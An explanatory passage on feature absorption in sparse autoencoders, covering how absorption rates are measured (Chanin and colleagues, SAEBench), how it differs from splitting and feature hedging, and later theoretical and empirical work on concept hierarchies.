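To measure how common absorption is beyond the single example of "short", Chanin and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a procedure that a program can apply to every letter in every SAE.

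The program first has to identify which latents should fire for a given letter, and there may be more than one. In an SAE from layer 0, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents align with the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on lower-case tokens, such as "la" and "li" inside longer words, and latent 7657 fires on upper-case ones, such as the start of "LIFT". This is ordinary feature splitting rather than absorption, because both latents have a clear meaning and together they cover the letter.

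A method called k-sparse probing separates the two situations. The program trains a classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keeps the k latents with the largest weights. It then trains an ordinary probe on only those k latents and records its F1 score. Starting from k = 1, the program adds one latent at a time and counts each one as another main latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

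For L, adding a second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each latent after that raised it by less than 0.01, so L has two main latents. For N, no added latent raised the score by as much as 0.01, so N has one main latent.

The threshold works because an absorbing latent usually covers only a few tokens. Adding the "short" latent to the "starts with S" latent recovers only a handful of the many tokens that start with S, so the F1 score hardly changes. The rule should be less reliable for rare letters. Suppose only 50 tokens start with a letter, and its main latent fires on 40 of them and on nothing else. An absorbing latent that covers three of the other ten would raise recall from 80% to 86% and F1 from 0.889 to 0.925. This increase of 0.036 is above the threshold, so the program would treat the absorbing latent as a second main latent and find no absorption on those three tokens.

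### The absorption rate

With the main latents identified, the program works through the test tokens for each letter:

1. It lists the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, it takes a random sample of 200.
2. For each token on the list, it estimates how much ablating each latent would change m. Ablating latents one by one would be slow, so it uses integrated gradients, an approximation based on how sensitive m is to each latent's value.
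3. It picks the latent with the largest effect and counts the token as absorbed if that latent passes two tests: its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
4. It divides the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly. The result is the absorption rate.

For example, suppose the probe correctly classifies 950 tokens starting with a certain letter. The main latents fire on 880 of these and miss 70. If 30 of the 70 pass both tests, the absorption rate is 30/950, or about 3.2%. The procedure doesn't count the other 40 misses as absorption.

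The rate is the fraction of all 950 tokens that the main latents miss because of absorption. Absorption accounts for 30 of the 70 misses in this example, or 43%, but the rate does not measure that share. Because the rate leaves out misses with other causes, two SAEs with the same rate can differ greatly in how many tokens their main latents miss.

Chanin and colleagues set all three thresholds by inspecting examples, and they judge that the exact values make little difference. Any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would separate splitting from absorption about as well. The similarity threshold of 0.025 mainly screens out unrelated latents, since most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. They expect any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 to work for the lead over the next latent. They also tried using the highest logit of the wrong letters in m instead of the average.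 In layers 0 to 3 the results were nearly identical, though the average, which they kept, gave slightly lower rates.

### Cases that the rate leaves out

Chanin and colleagues expect the procedure to underestimate absorption because it counts only clear-cut cases. If two latents together replace the main one, the token might not count because neither leads by 1.0. The procedure also excludes tokens on which the main latent fires weakly, so it misses partial absorption.

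The ablation method also stops working in the later layers. To answer the prompt, the model has to move the first letter from the position of the word to the end of the prompt, where it writes the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, this happens at around layer 18. After that, ablations at the word's position have almost no effect on the answer. Chanin and colleagues therefore report absorption rates only for layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26 layers. They believe absorption continues in the later layers, but they can't confirm it with this method.

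The method also needs a prompt that reliably gets the model to use the concept and answer in one token. An absorption rate based on ablation therefore depends on the model's performance as well as on the SAE. Jakub Dvořák repeated the first-letter experiments in a blog post, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, and found that the measured absorption rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy at naming first letters rose from 53% to 97%.

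### SAEBench's version

SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, includes a version of the measure without these restrictions. Chanin helped write it, and an appendix to the later version of his own paper describes much the same changes. The SAEBench version keeps the first-letter task, the probes and the method for finding main latents, but instead of using ablation, it calculates how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction.

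| | Absorption rate (Chanin and colleagues) | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| How it identifies an absorbing latent | Effect of ablation on the model's answer | Contribution along the probe's direction |
| Main latents | All silent | Silent or firing weakly |
| Absorbing latents | One, with a clear lead | Any number |
| Result for each token | Absorbed or not | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | 0 to 17 | All |

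Karvonen and colleagues made the changes after inspecting individual cases that the original measure missed. Often the main latent fired weakly and other latents compensated, and often the compensation was spread across several latents. In some SAEs, most of the absorption they saw took one or both of these forms.

The score for a token starts from the projection of the activation vector onto the probe's direction, x·p, which measures how strongly the activations represent the letter. Each active latent contributes its value multiplied by the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total from all the other latents whose contributions are positive. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is less than x·p, the score is:

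absorption score = A / (A + M)

If M is equal to or greater than x·p, the main latents already account for the whole letter and the score is 0.

The following values for "short" are invented, apart from the two similarities, which are roughly those of latents 6510 and 1085. Suppose that x·p is 10 and that four latents are active:

| Latent | Value | Similarity with the probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
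| Main latent, "starts with S" | 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| "short" | 50 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| A third latent | 20 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| A fourth latent | 10 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The main latent's contribution, M, is 1.2, which is below 10, so the token qualifies. The fourth latent's contribution is negative and does not count toward A, so A is 6.0 + 0.8 = 6.8. The score is 6.8/(6.8 + 1.2) = 0.85, so latents other than the main one supply 85% of the letter's representation in the SAE.

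The original absorption rate would not count this token, because the main latent fires. If it did not fire, M would be 0 and the SAEBench score would rise to 1.

An SAE's total score is the average score of all the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench publishes 1 minus this average so that higher numbers are better, as in its other tests. On that scale, the token above would score 0.15.

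### What a score can mix together

The formula has optional thresholds for leaving out small contributions, but SAEBench's settings turn them off. SAEBench sets no minimum for an absorbing latent's similarity to the probe or for the latents' joint contribution, and no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Every latent that happens to point even slightly towards the probe's direction therefore adds to A.

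Suppose the main latent fires on "snake" as it should and contributes 9.0 out of 10, while dozens of unrelated latents have small overlaps with the probe that add up to 0.6. The score is 0.6/9.6, or about 0.06, even though no absorption has occurred. If the main latent contributed 10, the score would be 0.

An average of 0.06 could therefore mean that an SAE fully absorbs 6% of tokens and represents the others perfectly, or that it has a little overlap on every token and no absorption in the original sense. The main latent misses tokens only in the first case, which makes a big difference to anyone using it as a classifier. Chanin and colleagues don't claim that either kind of measure is always better. A measure that includes partial absorption gives a fuller picture of an SAE, but one that requires the main latent to be inactive suits testing whether that latent detects what its label describes.

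Some later papers report both the average fraction absorbed and full absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the first-letter task on GPT-2 SAEs. It excludes letters for which the probe's F1 score is 0.6 or lower, since an inaccurate probe is a poor reference. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead applies a threshold to the latents, accepting one as representing a first letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

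A more basic weakness of projection is that it does not show whether the model uses what the latent contributes. Dvořák compared projection with ablation on a different property, whether a token is capitalised. A single latent seemed to have replaced the main one on 12% of the tokens he examined in one projection test, compared with 3% for a random direction. When he used ablation instead, he found no such replacement on any of 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in the larger Gemma-2-9B.

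Dvořák concludes that the projection measure overstates absorption for this property, but he describes the effect as small, and his evidence covers only one property and one family of models. His version of the measure counts a token only when one latent dominates the others, while SAEBench's usual score adds up contributions of any size, so his percentages can't be read as errors in published SAEBench results. They do show that a latent can have a noticeable component along a probe's direction without the model relying on it. The second ablation of latent 1085 ruled out this possibility for "short".

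The change also makes it practical to compare hundreds of SAEs. Measuring absorption in an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 26 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after 33 minutes of preparation that researchers do only once per model. Small differences in the scores still call for caution. Chanin's audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using two of the benchmark's other tests at all and finds the rest noisier and less able to distinguish between SAEs than researchers had assumed.

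### How much absorption the experiments found

In Gemma Scope, absorption rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found no obvious pattern by layer, but rates differed widely between letters, even within the same SAE.

Both trends fit the explanation from the toy models. A wider dictionary has room for more latents that each respond to a single word, any of which could become an absorbing latent. At a lower L0, fewer latents are active on average, so it matters more that absorption saves one.

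Dvořák's repetition gives an idea of the size of the effect. For Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12, he measured an average rate of 3.2%:

| L0 | Absorption |
|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 445 | 1.0% |

He notes that these figures are about a third of those SAEBench gives for comparable SAEs, and he attributes the difference to Google's better training. In the post, he does not state which of the two measures produced them, so part of the gap may come from the measure rather than the SAEs.

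These small rates are averages over all the words that start with a letter, and the misses are spread unevenly across those words. The main latent in the layer 3 SAE misses "short" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word, so it is likely to miss the word again the next time it appears. If the words that matter to a user have their own latents, the main latent's recall on them can be far below its average.

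SAEBench found the same trends in SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption generally fell as L0 rose, and it increased with dictionary size in every design tested, though only slightly in one. The trends differed substantially for Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less reliably, in which case there may be no solid "starts with S" feature for an SAE to recover or absorb.

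All of Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, so absorption could have been specific to that design or to Gemma. To check, Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They trained ReLU SAEs for both models, each on 500 million tokens, and also TopK SAEs for Llama. Absorption occurred in all three sets of SAEs.

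| | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 25 to 50 | 77 to 83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 to 110 | 74 to 89% |

There were only a few of these SAEs because computing power was limited. They show that absorption occurs in more than one design and more than one model, but they are a weak basis for ranking designs. They also reconstruct the activations imperfectly, as the table shows, and some first-letter information may be in the part they leave out.

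A later study, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), applied a similar test to ReLU and TopK SAEs of three widths and again found more absorption in wider and sparser ones. But in its sparsest ReLU SAEs, with an L0 below about 50, the latents that best matched a letter fired on only 9 to 70% of its tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the tokens they missed. Recall was low because these SAEs had not learned a latent for the letter.

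## Telling absorption apart from other reasons a latent stays silent

If a latent labelled "starts with S" does not fire on a word that starts with S, absorption is one possible explanation. There are at least four others, and some of them are not faults in the SAE.

| Explanation | What happens on the silent token | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the feature there | The activations lack the "starts with S" direction | A probe that is accurate on other words fails on this one too |
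| Weak signal | The latent's value is positive but below its threshold, and no other latent supplies the direction | Read the value before the threshold, and look for the direction in the reconstruction |
| Feature splitting | Another latent covers a recognisable group, such as upper-case words | Adding that latent to a k-sparse probe clearly raises the F1 score |
| Absorption | A more specific latent supplies the direction | Ablate that latent with and without its component along the probe's direction |
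| The label is too broad | The latent tracks a narrower or different property | Score the latent against that other property |

### Sorting the silent tokens

The probe comes first because it shows whether the latent had anything to detect. If a probe that classifies other S words correctly fails on this one, the activations may not contain the feature. But if the language model can still name the word's first letter, either the probe is wrong or the model works out the letter in a later layer than the one the SAE reads.

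If the probe succeeds, the next step is to check whether the SAE's reconstruction preserves the component along the probe's direction. For example, the activations for "short" might measure 10 along that direction, as they do for other S words. If the reconstruction also measures about 10, other latents are supplying the component in place of the silent one. If it measures about 1, most of the component is in the reconstruction error. The decoder's constant offset adds the same amount to every token's reconstruction, so words that do not start with S provide the baseline.

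A threshold can cause such a loss. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 outputs zero if its value before thresholding is 1.6. Leask and colleagues explain that after training, BatchTopK SAEs also apply a fixed threshold, estimated from the training data, instead of comparing values within a batch.

However, partial absorption can also leave the main latent's value just below the threshold. The reconstruction distinguishes the two cases because it contains the parent's direction only if another latent has added it.

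If another latent does supply the direction, the cause may be splitting or absorption. Chanin and colleagues define absorption as a harmful form of splitting in which the exceptions seem arbitrary. The upper-case and lower-case latents for L each follow a simple rule, but nothing about the letter S explains why its latent should stay silent on "short".

The k-sparse probing test measures how many tokens the extra latent covers. Suppose the main latent for B fires on every B word except those starting with "br", a second latent covers the "br" words, and neither fires on anything else. If "br" words make up 10% of B words, adding the second latent raises the F1 score from 0.947 to 1. That gain exceeds the threshold of 0.03, so the pair counts as splitting. Now suppose the exceptions are words starting with "by", which make up 2% of B words. The score rises only from 0.990 to 1, so the program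 can count the second latent as absorbing, although "by" is as easy to recognise as "br". Someone still has to read the missed words to see whether they form a natural group.

### Latents for the next token's first letter

A label such as "the letter R" could refer to the first letter of the current token or of the token the model is about to predict. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many latents in Gemma-2-2B that concern only the upcoming token.

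They were studying dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. For each latent in an SAE for the model's last layer, they calculated how much its decoder direction raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. They took the 100 tokens it raises most and the 100 it lowers most, and kept the latent if at least 90% of either list began with the same character, ignoring a leading space.

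This search found 114 latents. Of these, 21 were dense, about a fifth of all the dense latents in that layer. A latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Others are narrower, such as one for S followed by L (as in "slide"), which fires on 0.6% of tokens.

In the phrase "the red car", a latent that promotes words starting with R would fire on "the", where the model is predicting "red", but it need not fire on "red" itself. Public SAE dashboards show the tokens each latent promotes, so a reader could easily label this one "words starting with R". The latent would then appear to miss most R words, even though no other latent had absorbed anything from it.

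Scoring the latent separately against the first letter of the current token and that of the next token would reveal the error. The match with the next token may still be loose, because Sun and colleagues identified these latents by their effect on the output, not by when they fire. Only a few per cent of English words start with R, so a latent that fires on 16% of tokens can't be a precise detector of an upcoming R word. It may fire whenever an R word is one of several plausible continuations.

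The first-letter experiments on absorption avoid this mistake because each main latent is chosen by how well it classifies the current token, not by its label.

### Feature hedging

A latent can also mix in part of a related feature when the dictionary is too narrow to give each feature its own latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this fault hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

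The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent for a parent feature P and a child feature C. As before, both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, p₁₀ is the share of inputs that contain the parent alone, and p₁₁ is the share that contain both. Suppose the latent's encoder and decoder have the same direction, at an angle θ from P towards C:

latent's direction = P cos θ + C sin θ

When only the parent is present, the squared reconstruction error is sin²θ. When both are present, it is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², which equals 1 − sin 2θ. The average error is therefore:

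error = p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0, the latent tracks the parent exactly, and the error is p₁₁ because the reconstruction leaves out the child every time it occurs. Tilting the latent slightly towards C reduces this error roughly in proportion to the angle. The tilt also adds error on inputs with the parent alone, but that error grows with the square of the angle, so it is much smaller when the angle is small. Some tilt therefore always lowers the total error, and the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2p₁₁/p₁₀.

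Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for two sets of frequencies. For these, the formula gives:

| Parent alone | Parent with child | Best angle | Error at θ = 0 | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of inputs | 10% of inputs | 17° | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10% of inputs | 30% of inputs | 40° | 0.30 | 0.05 |

At 45°, the latent would be an equal mixture of parent and child, so in the second case it hardly represents the parent as a separate feature.

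Chanin and colleagues had already seen hedging when they trained single-latent SAEs on two features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second occurred with it and without it:

| Relation between the features | Second feature's rate when the first is present | Rate when the first is absent | What the latent learned |
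|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | The first feature plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same mixture, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first feature minus some of the second |

In the parent-child run, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. The formula predicts a ratio of 0.24 for these frequencies, so training came very close to the optimum. In the independent run, the decoder's offset still contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, exactly the frequency with which it occurred.

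A high sparsity penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated but don't form a hierarchy. In that case, the added component makes the latent fire on some inputs that contain only the second feature, which makes activations less sparse. In a hierarchy, the child feature never occurs without its parent, so adding a component of the child to the parent's latent causes no extra firing. A negative component also causes no extra firing.

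Adding a second latent removed the problem for the positively and negatively correlated features, and the SAE recovered both perfectly. For a parent and child, however, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. The two faults leave different traces in the main latent:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
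| Relation required | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Child's direction in the main latent's encoder | Subtracted | Added |
| Child's direction in the main latent's decoder | Absent | Added |
| Dictionaries in which it is worse | Wide | Narrow |

Hedging between a parent and a child feature makes the main latent fire more strongly on the child's tokens, so it can't explain why a "starts with S" latent is silent on "short". Hedging between negatively correlated features could explain it, because the encoder then subtracts the second feature, which lowers the latent's value on the rare tokens that contain both. Unlike in absorption, the decoder also subtracts the second feature, and no other latent needs to supply the missing direction.

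### Why width pushes the two faults in opposite directions

A narrow dictionary has fewer specific latents that could absorb a parent feature, but it also leaves more features without a latent of their own, and parts of those features end up in the latents it does have.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language-model SAEs by adding latents to them, reasoning that giving a feature its own latent should remove that feature from the other latents. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents to each, and trained them on another 250 million. They also trained a copy of each SAE without the new latents on the same additional tokens. They then compared the two versions to measure how much the new latents had changed the decoder directions of the old ones.

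Their score, the hedging degree, is the average size of this change within the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions. They used decoders because, in the toy models, absorption changes the main latent's encoder but not its decoder, so the score depends on that pattern also holding in language models.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones. It fell as the width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. L0 had much less effect on it. The tests didn't include wider SAEs or models with more than two billion parameters, so they don't show how much hedging remains in the widest public SAEs.

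In one example, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents fired on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that often links a page to its stylesheet but has other uses. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the narrower stylesheet concept.

Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption is therefore likely to increase hedging. The same trade-off applies to designs that train narrow dictionaries inside wide ones.

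### A second meaning of "absorption"

In the first-letter experiments, the child's latent fires and the parent's latent does not. *HiPACE*, the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse outcome, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. In their example, a shared "fruit" direction replaces separate directions for apples, bananas and pears.

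They model each child as the parent's direction plus a part of its own with length α, and these separate parts are at right angles to one another and to the parent. When k children are present at once, the SAE can represent them in two ways. One latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs λk, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. A single parent latent costs only λ but loses every child's own part, which adds an error of α²k. The parent latent is cheaper when:

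λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and k = 2, for example, the threshold is 0.5. The formula is undefined at k = 1, where keeping the child's latent always gives a lower loss. A token such as "short" spells only one word, so the result does not apply to the first-letter case, where one child absorbs its parent even without siblings.

Zhang and colleagues separate three notions that researchers have called absorption:

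- Structural absorption concerns whether the dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent.
- Per-sample firing concerns whether a child's latent fires when several children are present.
- Subset skipping concerns whether a latent fires on all members of its concept or misses some of them.

Their theorem predicts only structural absorption. They classify the first-letter results as subset skipping, but they define that as a child's latent skipping cases, and in those experiments the parent's latent skips them.

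One test of the theory on a language model used families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words into hierarchies. For each family, the test measured how much better the decoder directions of a Pythia-160M SAE matched the parent than the children. This difference tended to be larger in families with lower predicted thresholds. At layer 11, the rank correlation between threshold and difference was −0.91 on families not used to choose the measure, and random groups of words did not reproduce it.

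This evidence concerns directions in the dictionary, not when latents fire, so it can't show whether a "fruit" latent stays silent on "apple". Zhang and colleagues also preregistered a test based on firing, which measured how often the words in a family shared the same strongest latent. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41. They attribute much of this to family size, since any one latent is more likely to be the strongest by chance in a small family, and the correlations were close to zero after they corrected for it. Even the predicted result would not have shown that main latents miss cases, because a latent can fire without being the strongest.

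They also argue that hedging doesn't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they checked had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. This assumes that hedging makes the two directions differ, but according to the hedging paper it changes both in the same way, so it would also produce a high similarity. A high similarity doesn't rule out absorption in the first-letter sense either. If a latent's decoder gained just enough of the parent direction to have a similarity of 0.12 with it, as in the case of "short", its encoder and decoder could still have a similarity of about 0.99.

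### Is the latent wrong, or its label?

Even when the tests agree that absorption has occurred, there is room to disagree about what is at fault.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues blame the latent. They call a latent interpretable if it behaves as a reasonable inspection of its activations suggests, and an S latent that skips "short" fails this test. The best argument for their view is that the exceptions come from the SAE, not the language model. The model treats "short" as an S word, and an SAE of a different width could have different exceptions. The latent's firing rule therefore partly reflects how the SAE divided features among its latents.

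This rule is arguably not arbitrary, because the latent fires on S words that no other latent already covers, which is what training rewards in the toy models. Someone who knew the rest of the dictionary could predict many of the exceptions, but this doesn't help a person who is monitoring a single latent.

The opposite view is that nothing is wrong with the latent and its label is false. A label is a claim about when a latent fires, so the latent's silence on "short" is a counterexample to "starts with S". The accurate label would be "starts with S, except 'short'", plus any other exceptions. Chanin and colleagues describe the encoder with a rule of this form in their diagram of absorption.

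Correcting the label is difficult partly for practical reasons. If absorption affects 3% of the 1,000 tokens that start with a given letter, the label needs about 30 exceptions, and reading examples on which the latent fired won't reveal them. The exceptions would also differ between SAEs, and partial absorption would make some of them depend on how strongly the feature is present.

A more basic objection is that the corrected label would describe when the main latent fires but misdescribe what it contributes. The latent's decoder still adds the plain "starts with S" direction, with no exception for "short". An accurate description therefore needs two labels, "starts with S" for the decoder and "starts with S, except 'short'" for the encoder, which makes the choice between a bad latent and a bad label less stark.

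Both views assume that "starts with S" and "short" are the right units to compare the dictionary with, but work by Leask and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. Their evidence suggests that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down into smaller ones.

Part of that evidence comes from moving latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Adding some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others overlapped with latents the smaller SAE already had, and adding them made its reconstructions worse unless the researchers removed the latents they overlapped with. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as though the larger SAE had combined them.

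Leask and colleagues illustrate the idea with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes has six latents, two of which are active on each object. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", has nine latents, but only one is active on each object. Both dictionaries can describe every object, and the pressure for sparsity favours the larger one.

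An SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions broke latents into similar combinations. The components of the "Einstein" latent included "words starting with a capital E", and those of a latent for rugby included "words starting with R". These look like the decoder half of absorption, but they don't show whether any first-letter latent stays silent on those words.

On this view, a dictionary with separate "starts with S" and "short" latents and one with an absorbing latent describe the same activations in two ways. The proof of absorption supports the comparison, since both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. If neither description is uniquely correct, calling one defective only expresses a preference, and researchers should choose whichever dictionary suits their task, as Leask and colleagues recommend.

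The evidence comes from only two language models and no very large SAEs, and the components explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues also remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Failing to find a unique decomposition with SAEs does not show that there isn't one.

The argument also barely affects the question about silence. Even if there are many acceptable ways to divide up the activations, a latent either fires on every S word or it doesn't. The second ablation of the "short" latent showed that the model relied on the S component when it named the letter. A latent that stays silent on "short" is an incomplete detector of S words, whether or not its dictionary is legitimate.

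## Absorption in geography, taxonomy and other concept hierarchies

First letters are easy to check, but few people need an SAE to identify them. Someone monitoring a language model is more likely to want a latent for a subject, such as European cities, infectious diseases or threats of violence. These subjects contain many parent-child pairs. For example, every mention of Lyon is a mention of a French city, and therefore of a European city.

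The proof of absorption covered one parent and one child, but hierarchies in geography and biology have several levels. An SAE without absorption would activate three latents for "Lyon": one for the city, one for France and one for Europe. A single absorbing latent could add all three directions. If the directions are at right angles, each feature has strength 1 and decoder vectors have length 1, this lowers the sum of the latents' values from 3 to √3, or by 42%. The reduction for a single parent and child is 29%. Training therefore favors absorption more strongly in longer chains, and Europe has thousands of descendants whose latents could absorb its direction and keep the Europe latent from activating.

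The result may also differ because a model's activations need not follow a real-world hierarchy. A model that reads "Lyon" in a restaurant review may not represent "Europe" at all. The parent concept may also take up more than one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work by Kiho Park and colleagues on the geometry of categorical and hierarchical concepts, in which a concept may correspond to a space of several dimensions or to a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart). One latent adds only one direction, so it can't cover such a shape alone.

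### A prediction that lost parents return

In the first-letter experiments, wider SAEs had more absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this trend eventually reverses. A parent feature that loses its latent in a medium-sized dictionary should regain one in a large dictionary, if enough latents can fire at once.

Peng and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that each activation vector contains at most K features, which they call atoms. They prove that if an SAE has too few latents to represent every atom but reconstructs activations nearly as well as its size allows, it learns the most common atoms, and that larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the SAE can activate K latents on each input, enough for every atom present.

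A second theorem covers families of one parent and two children. For every family that occurs often enough, the SAE has a latent that fires when the parent is present and a separate latent for each child. This looks incompatible with the proof that absorption lowers the loss. To see why both can be true, let P and C be the directions of a parent and a child, and let p and c be their strengths on some input. For any number d,

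pP + cC = (p − dc)P + c(C + dP)

The right-hand side describes the same SAEs as the proof of absorption. The main latent has the value p − dc, and the child's latent adds C + dP. The proof sets both strengths to 1, so d can rise to 1 without error. Peng and colleagues instead allow the child to be stronger than the parent. If p is 0.2, c is 0.9 and d is 0.5, the main latent would need a value of −0.25. Latents can't be negative, so the reconstruction contains 0.45 of the parent's direction instead of 0.2. The SAE avoids such errors on every input only if d is zero or negative, and the main latent then fires whenever the parent is present.

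Varying strengths alone do not prevent absorption, since they still led to partial absorption in the toy experiments. The more important difference is that Peng and colleagues assume no sparsity penalty and a limit of K active latents, so silencing the main latent brings no benefit. Dorrell's proof that separate, accurate latents for dogs and labradors are never optimal assumes a penalty on the latents' values. The BatchTopK toy model had no penalty, but its limit was lower than the number of features in an average input. The results agree once we account for the pressure for sparsity. A developer training an SAE on a language model doesn't know K, but simulations by Peng and colleagues suggest that the limit need not be exact.

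The guarantee is also weak for rare features. Suppose that features have no hierarchy and that the frequency of the nth most common feature falls as 1/n². The number of features that the theorem guarantees an SAE will recover then grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 latents, that is about 362 times an unspecified constant. The simulated SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

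### Word prefixes, cities and species

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so a latent here fires on a text and not on a single token. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings, and then looked for three hierarchies whose members they could list in advance:

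| Hierarchy | Members | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | The 200,000 most frequent English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Cities | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Organisms | 123,495 species, under 382,781 scientific and common names | 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families, 43 genera |

Every category has at least 100 members. For the cities, the researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is Lyon in" instead of bare names, because without the question no SAE of any width reliably detected the continent. Either the embedding of a bare name doesn't encode the continent, or no single latent captures it. A linear probe could distinguish these two explanations. In either case, a latent labelled "European cities" from its strongest examples could miss many ordinary mentions of those cities, even without absorption.

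For each category, Peng and colleagues chose one latent and one threshold:

1. They divided the members into a selection half and a test half.
2. For every latent that fired on the selection half, they tried each positive value it took there as a threshold, and counted the latent as detecting the category at or above that value.
3. They kept the latent and threshold with the highest F1 score.
4. They measured the F1 score of this pair on the test half.

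For example, a latent for France might take values around 0.30 on French cities and 0.05 on Belgian ones, and a threshold between the two excludes the Belgian cities. A latent that fires weakly because of partial absorption can also fall below the threshold and count as a miss. False positives lower the F1 score too, as does ordinary feature splitting, because the procedure allows only one latent per category. A low F1 score for a parent category is therefore consistent with absorption but doesn't establish it.

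The average F1 score generally rose with dictionary size at every level of all three hierarchies, and it was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The number of parent-child pairs in which two different latents both scored above 0.6 also rose. On average, parents did not disappear as dictionaries grew, which agrees with the prediction. But k, the limit on active latents, also grew, from 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents to 64 for those with up to 32,768 and 128 for the two largest. A higher L0 reduced absorption in the first-letter experiments, so the larger k may explain part of the improvement.

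As further support for the theory, Peng and colleagues report that about 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. This counts against the view that wider SAEs discard their broad latents, but it doesn't show whether those latents fail to fire on some of their cases. In the toy models, an absorbed parent latent keeps its decoder direction, so it would still have a match. When Peng and colleagues compared the latents' values on real texts, the figures were 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the Nvidia one. This comparison also counts a correlation of 0.7 as a match, so a matched latent could still miss some of its cases.

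### The latent for words starting with "a"

The clearest evidence in the study comes from one parent and four of its children. Peng and colleagues took the latent that best detected words starting with "a" in three of the Gemini SAEs and measured its recall separately for four two-letter prefixes:

| Dictionary size | k | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
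| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This measures missed cases directly, because the words are known in advance and each row uses the same latent. In the middle SAE, the latent for "a" misses about three quarters of the words that start with "ab". That SAE also has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which detect 78 to 89% of their own words. It has no separate latent for "ah", the only one of the four prefixes on which the "a" latent misses no words. Absorption predicts this pattern, since a parent's latent should fail to fire only where a child's latent can fire instead.

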